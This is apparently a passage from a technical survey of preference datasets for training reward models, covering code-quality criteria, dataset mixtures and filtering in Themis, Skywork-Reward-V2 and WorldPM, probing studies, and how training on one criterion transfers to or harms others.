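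The mix of languages also changes with the criterion. Python and C++ supply 87% of the pairs for execution efficiency but only 24% of those for memory efficiency. A model's scores on the two criteria could therefore differ partly because of how well it handles those languages.

About 95% of the test pairs compare two programs written by people, so high accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well a reward model would score a language model's programs in reinforcement learning.

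Three safeguards separate the test from the training data. The training commits date from before March 2019, the test commits date from June 2019 to January 2021, and the two sets come from different repositories. Paul and colleagues also removed any training pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt in their test, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench or RM-Bench.

The last check compares prompts, not code. It should work well for contest problems, which usually keep their original wording. It is weaker for commits because a language model writes each prompt from scratch, so two copies of the same code could have prompts that share few words. For commits, the separation depends mainly on the dates, the repositories and the earlier removal of near-duplicates.

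These safeguards keep individual examples apart, but much of the test still resembles the training data. About three quarters of the test pairs come from commits or from CodeNet, a large archive of contest submissions, and both also supply training pairs. The commits in both datasets were selected, reviewed and given prompts through the same process. If that process favours a certain kind of edit as a readability improvement, a reward model can learn to prefer such edits in training and score higher on the test for doing so.

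The risk varies by criterion. Commits supply 17% of the test pairs for correctness and 18% for execution efficiency, but 78% for security, 87% for memory efficiency and 91% for readability. The readability pairs that don't come from commits are 128 Python changes that a static analyser had verified. The largest Themis reward model ranked 90% of the readability pairs from commits correctly but only 59% of these 128, though most other reward models also did worse on them.

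### Other ways to label code

Some datasets use a language model's judgement for every label. For each of 10,000 coding requests, *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) collected four answers from a pool of 14 models. It assigned 2,000 requests to each of five criteria: instruction-following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. The criteria exclude correctness because they were meant to complement it.

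Each model that answered a request also received a short principle related to the assigned criterion, chosen at random from a list of ten. This made the answers more varied. GPT-3.5 then scored the four answers together, giving each a score from 1 to 5 and a written reason. CodeUltraFeedback scores each answer on only one criterion, whereas UltraFeedback scores each on four. Nobody ran the code to produce these scores, so the efficiency scores are GPT-3.5's estimates from reading the code.

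A criterion's wording strongly affects what it measures, as the readability instructions show. These are to judge whether the code is clear, but the description of every score from 1 to 5 also mentions comments or documentation. For example, GPT-3.5 gave a search program 2 out of 5 because "the code is clear, but the comments are minimal". A reward model trained on such scores could predict them well by detecting comments.

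GPT-3.5 was also one of the 14 models. Its answers averaged 3.69, behind GPT-4's 3.98 but ahead of the best open model's 3.39. They may well have been better than the open models' answers, but GPT-3.5 may, like GPT-4, favour its own answers, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, replaced opinion with tools and fixed rules. They started from 4,500 contest problems and combined solutions by people with solutions by three language models. For each of six criteria, a different procedure picked the better program:

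| Criterion | How the procedure picks the chosen program | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | It does better on tests, with harder tests counting more | 3,868 |
| Security | It lacks a vulnerability that the researchers added to the other program | 3,145 |
| Code smells (signs of poor structure) | The static analyser Pylint finds no problem in it | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | It executes fewer processor instructions | 3,358 |
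| Complexity | It has fewer independent paths through the code | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | It has fewer tokens | 3,349 |

Instruction counts vary less than run times because other processes on the machine hardly affect them. For efficiency, complexity and conciseness, the researchers compared only programs that had passed every test, so differences in correctness can't explain those labels. The measures may still be correlated, since a shorter program often has fewer paths through it.

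Yin and colleagues used the pairs to train models that write code, not reward models. For that purpose, they separate criteria by whether a best possible answer exists. A program that passes all the tests can't do better on correctness as they measure it. But there may always be a faster program than the chosen one, so an efficiency label only means that the chosen program ran faster than the rejected one.

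Fixed rules make labels easy to reproduce, but each rule covers only part of what programmers mean by good code. Yin and colleagues prefer concise code partly because it is easier to read, and Weyssow and colleagues also favour readable code in CodeUltraFeedback. Adding helpful comments to a program would probably raise its readability score in CodeUltraFeedback, but the commented version would lose on conciseness in Yin and colleagues' dataset if the token count includes comments. A reward model trained on one dataset could therefore seem to fail at readability on the other only because the two define it differently.

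Unlike the other datasets, the Code subset of HelpSteer3-Preference contains direct comparisons by people with software engineering experience. In addition to the general guidelines, Wang and colleagues told these annotators to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. Each label is a single overall preference, so it doesn't show how much weight annotators gave a bug compared with missing comments. Most answers contain an explanation as well as code, so a clear explanation could make up for mediocre code.

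Explicit human judgement of code is also expensive. In *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues compared labels from people, language models and automatic checks. People spent 23.4 person-minutes on each task and still left between 15.1% and 40.3% of tasks unsolved. They tended to judge correctness more accurately than language models did, but other criteria less accurately. Paying programmers to compare more code may therefore help least with the criteria that tests can't label.

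## How are datasets combined into one training mixture, and does selection matter more than size?

Developers usually merge several preference datasets, because few are large and varied enough on their own to train a general reward model. They decide which sources to include, how much to take from each, and whether to train on everything at once or in stages. They also remove duplicates and pairs that overlap with the tests they plan to use. The main difficulty is that each dataset has its own rule for what makes an answer better, and merging the datasets doesn't reconcile those rules.

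### The general mixture behind Themis

Paul and colleagues trained their code reward models in two stages. Themis-CodePreference was the data for the second. The first used Themis-GeneralPreference, a mixture meant to teach broader ideas of a good answer, such as relevance, helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper lists nine sources:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What distinguishes the chosen answer |
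|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR-Pile | 41,924 | 41.6% | It matches a code search query |
| Skywork-Preference | 30,146 | 29.9% | Depends on the subset |
| StackExchange | 12,139 | 12.1% | Forum users scored it higher |
| LMArena | 7,068 | 7.0% | A user voted for it over another model's answer |
| Tulu-IF | 3,705 | 3.7% | It follows the instructions in the prompt |
| Prometheus | 2,864 | 2.8% | It is more helpful or less harmful |
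| HelpSteer3 | 1,452 | 1.4% | Annotators preferred it by a wide margin |
| Argilla (mathematics) | 1,042 | 1.0% | It has a better style, though both answers reach the same result |
| Truthy-DPO | 377 | 0.4% | It is more truthful, according to a synthetic label |

These counts add up to 100,717, but the paper gives the total as more than 110,000, and the project page by Paul and colleagues gives 110,598. That leaves 9,881 pairs without a listed source. The shares above are based on the 100,717 listed pairs. CodeR-Pile's true share could be from 38 to 47%, depending on where the missing pairs belong, so it is the largest source in any case.

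A mixture described as general therefore consists largely of code search results. Only StackExchange, LMArena and HelpSteer3, which together make up about a fifth of the total, consist entirely of choices people made between answers. Skywork-Preference adds some more of these choices through HelpSteer2, one of the subsets used here. The other subsets used are WildGuard, which covers safety; Magpie, whose prompts and answers both come from language models; and OffsetBias, in which the rejected answers are well written but wrong or off topic.

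Paul and colleagues also selected within sources. From HelpSteer3, they took only the wide-margin pairs in the General and STEM subsets, about 6% of the pairs in those subsets. Wide margins make labels more reliable, but this rule, like HelpSteer3's own agreement filter, probably removes many comparisons in which criteria conflict.

The number of passes through each dataset also affects the proportions. The reward models were trained on the general mixture twice and the code data once, so general pairs are about 24% of all pairs but about 38% of the comparisons used in training. The code data came last, with smaller weight updates, which should help preserve what the models learned in the first stage. In an experiment by Paul and colleagues, the general stage added about two percentage points of accuracy on their code test.

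### Removing duplicates and test questions

Public datasets often reuse one another's material, and a pair that appears five times has five times the influence on training. Paul and colleagues removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates how many short runs of text two documents share. They used runs of 20 units and treated two documents as duplicates if at least 75% of the distinct runs across the two appeared in both.

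Suppose the units are words and two 200-word texts differ by one word in the middle. Each text has 181 runs of 20 words, and 161 of them appear in both. The two texts have 201 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 161/201, or 80%, and the filter removes one copy. If the texts differ by two words far apart, the similarity falls to 64% and the filter keeps both. The filter therefore catches copies but few paraphrases, especially in short texts. Paul and colleagues also ran it separately on the general and code collections. CodeR-Pile supplies pairs to both collections, and this step wouldn't catch a pair that appears in each.

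*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule for a much larger pool, removing a pair only if its conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer all matched those of another pair. If two datasets contain the same two answers with opposite labels, this rule keeps both pairs, even though they contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues used the same check for 13-word matches as the Themis team to keep test questions out of the training data. About 23% of the pairs it flagged were false alarms, because passages of this length can match by chance. They also searched both prompts and answers for matches as short as five words, had a language model review the results, and found no more test material.

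### How Skywork-Reward-V2 chose 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues started from SynPref-40M, a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. Requests for information make up 40% of the pool and coding 33%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the pairs with trustworthy labels without having people read all 40 million.

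In the first stage, people labelled a small set of pairs, and language models extended their judgements to fewer than a million pairs. For each pair, a language model first noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then used these notes to choose the better answer. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to check it. They could consult language models but remained responsible for the decision.

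The team then repeated three steps over eight rounds:

1. They trained a reward model on the pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs labelled by people.
2. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly. A wrongly ranked pair brought in eight. A correctly ranked pair brought in four if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one if it gave 0.9.
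3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs and needed no further human labels. Language models judged a pair again, with human-labelled examples as before, only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with the pair's original label. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models. This left 26 million pairs.

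People directly labelled very little of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues say fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. Their team of under 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total nearer 100,000, or 0.4% of the dataset.

Because reward models do the filtering, their mistakes could carry over into the filtered data. To test this, Liu and colleagues had people judge a random sample of the filter's decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering together, people agreed with only 71% and 60%, respectively. Still, if the sample is representative, people would disagree with about one in seven of the labels that the better filter kept.

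### What selection added

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data on an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. The scores below are averages over six reward model tests during the first stage:

| Training data | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Pairs selected by models, without human labels | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
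| Pairs selected with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, a model trained on pairs selected with human guidance scored 6.8 points higher than one trained on all the pairs. Adding 12 million more unselected pairs in the second stage produced no improvement over the starting model. But when a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on only about 290,000 selected pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, it beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

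Size did matter once the labels were good. The score in the third row rose five points between rounds 1 and 8 as the dataset grew, although part of that gain may come from targeting the model's weak spots rather than from volume. The last row suggests that many discarded pairs were useful comparisons with the wrong label. In the final version, adding pairs from the 14 million that selection had discarded, with their labels reversed, raised the average over seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6.

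Human annotation helped more when annotators had more information and tools. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied what the annotators had to work with. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 with the notes on each pair, and by 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because models trained on the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before any annotation.

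Simply merging public datasets achieved little. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them. The combined model averaged 68.9 and the best single-dataset model 69.4, a difference too small to be meaningful. The model trained only on HelpSteer3, roughly 40,000 human-labelled pairs that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had collected, reached 68.2, so adding all the other datasets would have gained less than a point.

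The starting model also had a large effect. With the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 and one built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3, though both have about 8 billion parameters. That gap is almost as large as the one between selected and unselected data, so comparisons of mixtures mean little unless the starting model is the same.

Most of these tests have clear right answers. Annotators also prioritised pairs where the choice was objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better, so some of the gain may come from making the training data more like the tests. But the reward models also helped when used to train Llama 3.1, which averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability with the best new reward model, compared with 34.4 with the better of two earlier Skywork reward models.

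### Which abilities improve with more data

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, instead used a very large number of forum votes as training data. For each question, the researchers randomly picked two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more net votes as chosen.

They first compared forums, using 800,000 pairs from each and the same starting model with 7 billion parameters:

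| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange, all boards | StackExchange, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Correct answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

On RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness and was labelled mainly by GPT-4, StackExchange data scored 17 points higher than the same amount of Reddit data. Data from the mathematics board alone did about as well as data from all of StackExchange, so how a community votes seems to matter more than what it discusses.

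Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

- **Tests with deliberately flawed answers.** These contain inserted factual errors or fluent answers that miss the question. The loss followed a power law at every model size, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage.
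- **Tests with verifiable answers.** These cover mathematics, code, knowledge and exact instructions. Larger models improved on more of them, while smaller models improved little or not at all.
- **Tests of subjective preference.** These rely on the choices of people or of language models acting as judges. More data brought no clear improvement at any size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the last result. As training went on, length and richness of detail influenced their models less, but some of the subjective tests reward those features. A model could therefore get better at judging substance without matching the tests' human or model labels more often.

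Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that unselected data doesn't help. This is probably partly because all 15 million of Wang and colleagues' pairs come from one source, chosen for its quality, and follow one labelling rule, while the Skywork pool combines dozens of rules. Model size may matter too, since the gains on verifiable answers appeared mainly in larger models. Liu and colleagues also measured average accuracy, which can stay flat when some abilities improve and others don't.

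Forum data is also useful as a first stage of training. Wang and colleagues took models trained on forum data and trained them further on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Starting from a forum-trained model improved many results by more than 5%, and it helped most when the human dataset was small.

However, a large dataset can still lack the comparisons that a particular criterion requires. Paul and colleagues tested reward models from all three projects:

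| Reward model | Parameters | Preference pairs | Code test, overall | Execution efficiency | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM | 72 billion | 15 million, plus later training | 77.0 | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 26 million | 80.0 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| Themis | 8 billion | About 465,000 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 65.9 |

The Skywork and Themis models compared here both started from Qwen3. Themis was trained on less than 2% as many pairs as Skywork but was far better at judging efficiency, because many of its pairs compare a fast program with a slow one. Themis also had an advantage because the test was built with the same pipeline as much of its training data. Skywork led by 11 points on the general questions in RewardBench 2.

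### When datasets disagree

In Liu and colleagues' tests of single datasets, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF agreed with LMArena votes on 41.9% of pairs, so more often than not it preferred the answer voters rejected. A model trained on 100,000 LMArena votes agreed on 69.4%. Refusals may explain the difference, since refusing can make an answer less harmful but rarely pleases a voter.

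LMArena votes also differ from more controlled judgements. The model trained on those 100,000 votes scored 58.4 on RM-Bench, which separates substance from style. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 70.4 there, although it predicted the votes less accurately. Themis-GeneralPreference combines LMArena votes with OffsetBias pairs, which teach a model to reject well-written answers that are wrong. The two sources may therefore favour different answers when the better-written one is less accurate.

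The Bradley-Terry loss resolves such conflicts in favour of whichever preference has more pairs. Suppose 70,000 pairs favour detailed answers and 30,000 otherwise similar pairs favour brief ones. The loss is lowest when the model gives the detailed answer a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. The detailed answer then always scores higher, so the pairs favouring brief answers never affect which answer a user gets. Doubling the size of one dataset can change the outcome even if nobody decided that its criterion matters more.

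The model can also fit both datasets if something in the text shows which one a pair came from. For instance, if one dataset uses more formatting, the model could learn to prefer detail in formatted text and brevity elsewhere. This may be why Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on shortcuts such as text format. They reported that including a written description of what to reward in each pair helped avoid the problem, but they didn't study this in detail or give figures.

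Developers can look for conflicts between datasets before merging them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles that explain the choices recorded in a preference dataset, so a developer could compare the principles behind two datasets. Liu and colleagues instead resolve conflicts with reward models trained under human guidance. This makes the labels more consistent, but where people reasonably disagree, it lets the views of fewer than 20 annotators influence millions of pairs.

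Outsiders can't do this analysis on private mixtures. For example, InternLM2-Reward's developers trained it on 2.4 million pairs that they haven't released. Others can measure how well it judges answers, but they can't remove one source and retrain it to see which judgements depend on that source. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report that adding WorldPM to Qwen's internal training improved results by 4 to 8% on the company's own evaluations, but outsiders can't reproduce that gain without those evaluations.

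## Does training on one criterion teach a reward model to judge by others?

Correctness labels are easy to produce because tests can generate them, but labels for readability or memory use take more work. Developers could skip most of that work if a reward model trained on correctness could also judge the other criteria. A model trained on correctness judges them better than chance, but much worse than a model trained on them directly. Training on one criterion can also make a model worse at judging by another.

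### Existing reward models on the Themis test

Paul and colleagues ran more than 40 existing reward models on their code test. The table compares four of them with the smallest Themis model (figures are pairwise accuracy in percent):

| Reward model | Main training data | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | General preferences | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
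| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General preferences | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Test results for code | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | Five code criteria | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |

All four existing models do best on correctness. On every other criterion, even Athene scores lower than a Themis model less than a hundredth of its size, though Themis has an advantage because the test resembles its training data.

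The mathematics model AceMath does well only on correctness, and mainly on short, self-contained programs. It correctly ranks 99% of pairs in which the rejected program is a short exercise solution with an inserted bug, but only 58% of pairs from bug-fixing commits.

The columns differ in more than the criterion, since commits supply most of the pairs for memory, readability and security but few of those for correctness. Scores on commits alone remove that difference:

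| Reward model | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79.9 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 58.1 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 60.1 | 56.6 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 43.2 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 47.9 | 47.7 |

Skywork judges readability and security in commits about as well as it judges correctness. Much of its apparent weakness on those two criteria therefore comes from the type of code.

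AceCodeRM-32B scored 40.5% on memory and 43% on 825 pairs from bug-fixing commits, where it usually preferred the buggy version. Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 43% on that many pairs. Both low scores may come from something that newer versions of files have in common, such as extra length, rather than from a failure to understand memory use. Training on test results doesn't always have this effect, since the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM scored 60.6% on memory.

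Skywork does seem to have a real weakness in judging execution efficiency. Most of the test pairs for this criterion are contest solutions that differ in speed, and Skywork ranked only 59% of the C++ pairs and 65% of the Python pairs correctly. On two sets that pair buggy contest solutions with fixed ones, it ranked 85% and 98% correctly. The type of code is similar, so the criterion probably accounts for most of the gap.

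### Training on one criterion at a time

Paul and colleagues also trained five versions of their 8-billion-parameter model, each on the code pairs for a single criterion. Bold marks each model's score on the criterion it was trained on. The last column is the unweighted mean across the five criteria, calculated from the published scores.

| Training criterion | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security | Average over all pairs | Mean of the criteria |
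|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | **90.3** | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 78.6 | 71.4 |
| Execution efficiency | 74.9 | **82.7** | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| Memory efficiency | 70.0 | 67.8 | **83.7** | 56.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Readability | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | **71.1** | 67.7 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Security | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | **87.3** | 73.4 | 71.6 |
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 89.4 |

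Paul and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation because the single-criterion models outperform most existing models of similar size. But that comparison uses the average over all pairs, which includes each model's own criterion, and more than half of the pairs test correctness. When each criterion counts equally, the correctness-only model's score drops from 78.6% to 71.4%. Skywork, which also started from Qwen3 but was trained on general preferences, scores 74.7% on the same measure.

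A stricter check is to compare the correctness-only model with existing reward models on the four criteria other than correctness. The published results cover 18 existing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correctness-only model beats all 18 on security and 15 on memory efficiency, but only 8 on execution efficiency and 6 on readability. By the standard of existing models, transfer is good for the first two criteria and mediocre for the other two. On all four, the correctness-only model is still 18 to 25 points behind the model trained on everything.

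Paul and colleagues also report that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than training on those criteria transfers to correctness. The table gives this little support. The correctness-only model averages 66.7% on the other four criteria, while the four models trained on those criteria average 75.0% on correctness. This comparison isn't decisive, because most reward models score higher on the correctness pairs. But comparing the models within each criterion doesn't support the claim much either. Among the four models not trained on the criterion being tested, the correctness-only model is the best on readability and security, the third best on memory efficiency and the worst on execution efficiency.

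The experiment also lacks a baseline. All the models had already been trained on general preferences in the first stage, so some of their ability on unseen criteria may predate the code training. Paul and colleagues released the models from the end of that stage but did not report their code scores. Without those scores, we can't tell whether training on correctness raised or lowered the model's accuracy on readability to 62.3%.

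In a separate experiment, Paul and colleagues trained a model on all five criteria with and without the general stage, leaving out their additional loss terms both times. The version with the general stage scored 3.0 points higher on correctness, 2.0 on readability and 1.2 on security, but almost the same on both kinds of efficiency.

The single-criterion models were probably also trained on different amounts of data. Sources other than commits supply about 142,000 correctness pairs but only about 39,000 security pairs. Readability pairs come almost entirely from commits, which also supply pairs for the other four criteria. Paul and colleagues matched the number of pairs when they compared programming languages, but they don't say that they did so for criteria. Differences in the amount of data may therefore explain some of the differences between rows.

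The best evidence of transfer is in the bottom row. The model trained on all five criteria beats each single-criterion model on the criterion that model was trained on, by about 1 point for correctness and execution efficiency, 6 for security, 8 for memory efficiency and 15 for readability. Since the full dataset includes the pairs for each criterion, the gain must come from adding the others. Part of it could come from simply training on more code, which could be tested for readability by adding an equal number of readability pairs instead. Either way, pairs for other criteria help when added to a criterion's own pairs but work poorly as a replacement.

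### Labels that measure two criteria at once

Paul and colleagues think training on correctness transfers well because improving code in other ways often changes what it does. For example, a function might open any file whose name a user types until a programmer changes it to reject names that point outside a permitted folder. The change closes a security hole and also makes the function handle bad input properly. A reward model trained only on correctness could prefer the new version for its handling of bad input, without having learned anything about attackers.

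A simple calculation shows how much of the apparent transfer this overlap could explain. Suppose that the better program is also the more correct one in a share q of the test pairs for some other criterion. Suppose also that the correctness-only model ranks 90% of those pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

Its actual scores would require the following shares:

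| Criterion | Accuracy of the correctness-only model | Share of overlapping pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 75.6% | 64% |
| Memory efficiency | 70.1% | 50% |
| Readability | 62.3% | 31% |
| Execution efficiency | 58.8% | 22% |

Paul and colleagues tried to exclude changes with several purposes, but they don't report how much overlap remains. Overlap of this size would explain every score even if the model had learned none of the four criteria. The low score for execution efficiency fits this explanation, because about two thirds of the test pairs for that criterion compare slow and fast contest solutions, and judging correctness can't separate two programs that both work.

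Overlap doesn't explain why transfer would mainly run from correctness to the other criteria. If security fixes also fix bugs, a model trained on security fixes should learn something about bugs, and the security-only model does rank 78.7% of the correctness pairs correctly.

Higher scores can also look like transfer between criteria when the training pairs for one criterion and the test pairs for another come from similar sources of code. The memory-only model scores 67.8% on execution efficiency, while the other three models without efficiency training score about 60%. Many memory training pairs are contest solutions with measured resource use, and so are most execution efficiency test pairs. The efficiency-only model has the lowest memory score, at 66.5%. Most memory test pairs come from commits, so its training data was less relevant to them, but there are only 289 memory test pairs,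 so a difference of a few points could be chance.

Training on pairs from the same source as the test pairs isn't always enough for a model to do well on a new criterion, however. The readability-only model learned almost entirely from commits, which also supply most of the test pairs for memory and security. If it had mainly learned to recognise the newer version of a file, it should have done well on both. But it scored 70.6% on memory, slightly below Skywork, and 67.7% on security, well below Skywork.

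Pairs in which two criteria conflict would give a clearer answer. For example, if one program is faster and the other uses less memory, a model that judges only by speed will pick the wrong program when the criterion is memory use.

### What reward models represent internally

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the final scores, so it can miss information that a reward model holds about a criterion that hardly affects its score. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) introduces MRMBench, a test for such information.

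Huo and colleagues left each reward model unchanged and trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each of six criteria. Each probe predicted a label from the internal state that determines the model's score. The harmlessness labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades how harmful answers are. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity came from the HelpSteer ratings.

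Each probe learned from about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, and its test had about 1,000. The easy version of MRMBench has two labels per criterion, such as correct and incorrect. The hard version has three, for example by adding "partially correct". These are some of the results on the hard version:

| Criterion | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
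| Harmlessness | 75.6 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness | 64.1 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Correctness | 46.5 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Coherence | 67.6 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 56.1 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Verbosity | 61.9 | 63.0 | 70.1 |
| Mean | 62.0 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

The baseline is a chat model that, according to the full results, was not trained on preference data. GPM, a reward model built from it, gains 12 points on harmlessness and 8 on helpfulness, but only 5 on correctness and about 1 on coherence and verbosity. Correctness is the weakest criterion for most models on the hard version, and no model ranks near the top on all six criteria.

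Some scores are less impressive than they look because the labels are uneven. On the easy version, 11 reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. In the training data for that probe, 87% of answers are labelled "basic", so these probes may have learned to give that label every time. Several scores also recur across models on the hard version, including 71.7% for helpfulness, 72.6% for coherence and 47.0% for correctness, perhaps for the same reason. If so, the best correctness score, about 52%, is only five points better than always choosing the most common label. The probes succeed most clearly on harmlessness, where they do well even though the labels are much more balanced.

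Huo and colleagues also checked whether probe scores predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models and used each to train a copy of the same language model. The probe scores correlated at 0.89 with the resulting language models' win rates, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. However, the ten reward models came from just two starting models and five amounts of data, so larger datasets may have raised both the probe scores and the win rates.

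These probes are trained on labels for the criterion they test, so a good result shows that the information is available, not that the reward model can use it unaided. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a probe without giving it labels for the test criteria. The probe used the internal state of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict whether an answer met a written criterion.

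The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on criteria for medical questions after training on criteria for science questions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so always giving the more common answer would score below 0.5. A probe trained on medical labels scored higher. Both the subject and the criteria changed in this test, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

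### When training on one criterion harms another

Some criteria conflict so strongly that learning one makes a model worse at the other, as with helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy improved more steadily with more data and larger models when they trained on either criterion alone than on both together. Similarly, in *RMB* (2024), strong reward models that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness.

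Training on one criterion can also make a reward model worse at judging by another when the two don't conflict. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 1,000 more pairs. Both answers in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was the chosen answer. They then tested the model on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice across eight subjects. Before the extra training, it scored the sound answer higher in every pair. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of the medical ones.

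The average gap between the scores of the sound and harmful answers fell from 37.1 to 3.0. Shrinking every gap by the same factor wouldn't have changed any rankings, but the standard deviation of the gaps fell proportionally less, from 13.3 to 2.3, so the average gap went from 2.8 standard deviations above zero to 1.3. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 9% of them are then below zero, which is close to the observed share of errors.

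Puri and Prakash found a matching change in the internal state at the end of the answer, the same state that MRMBench probes. The angle between the states for sound and harmful answers shrank from about 28 degrees to 4, which makes the two harder to tell apart. When they averaged the internal states over the whole answer, the angle shrank by at most 8.5 degrees. The model apparently still encoded much of the difference between sound and harmful advice, but less of that difference affected the score.

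This was an extreme case, because the extra training data contained no pairs that compared sound advice with harmful advice. The Themis model trained on all five criteria received pairs for each of them throughout training, and it did better on every criterion than the models trained on a single criterion.

Standard tests can miss this kind of damage. When Puri and Prakash instead trained the Skywork model to prefer harmful medical advice, it also preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs on the seven other subjects. Yet its RewardBench 2 score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, still slightly above the unmodified Qwen3 version's score.

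## Can a reward model apply a criterion it is given only in words?

A reward model trained on one criterion judges others poorly, and nobody can label pairs for every criterion that users might care about. Developers can instead state the criterion in a prompt that the model reads along with the request and the answer. Current reward models can use such prompts to some extent. They do best when the criterion concerns a visible feature of the answer and when their training data included pairs whose ranking depends on that criterion.

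### How a criterion prompt changes the learning problem

An ordinary reward model computes a score s(x, y) from a prompt x and an answer y. With a criterion prompt c, the score becomes s(c, x, y), and the Bradley-Terry rule applies as before, now to the gap between two answers under the same criterion:

d = s(c, x, y₁) − s(c, x, y₂)

The same two answers can now appear twice in the training data with opposite labels. For example, one program may be preferred for its speed and the other for its lower memory use. A model that is given the criterion can fit both labels. Without it, the labels contradict each other, and the loss is lowest when both programs get the same score.

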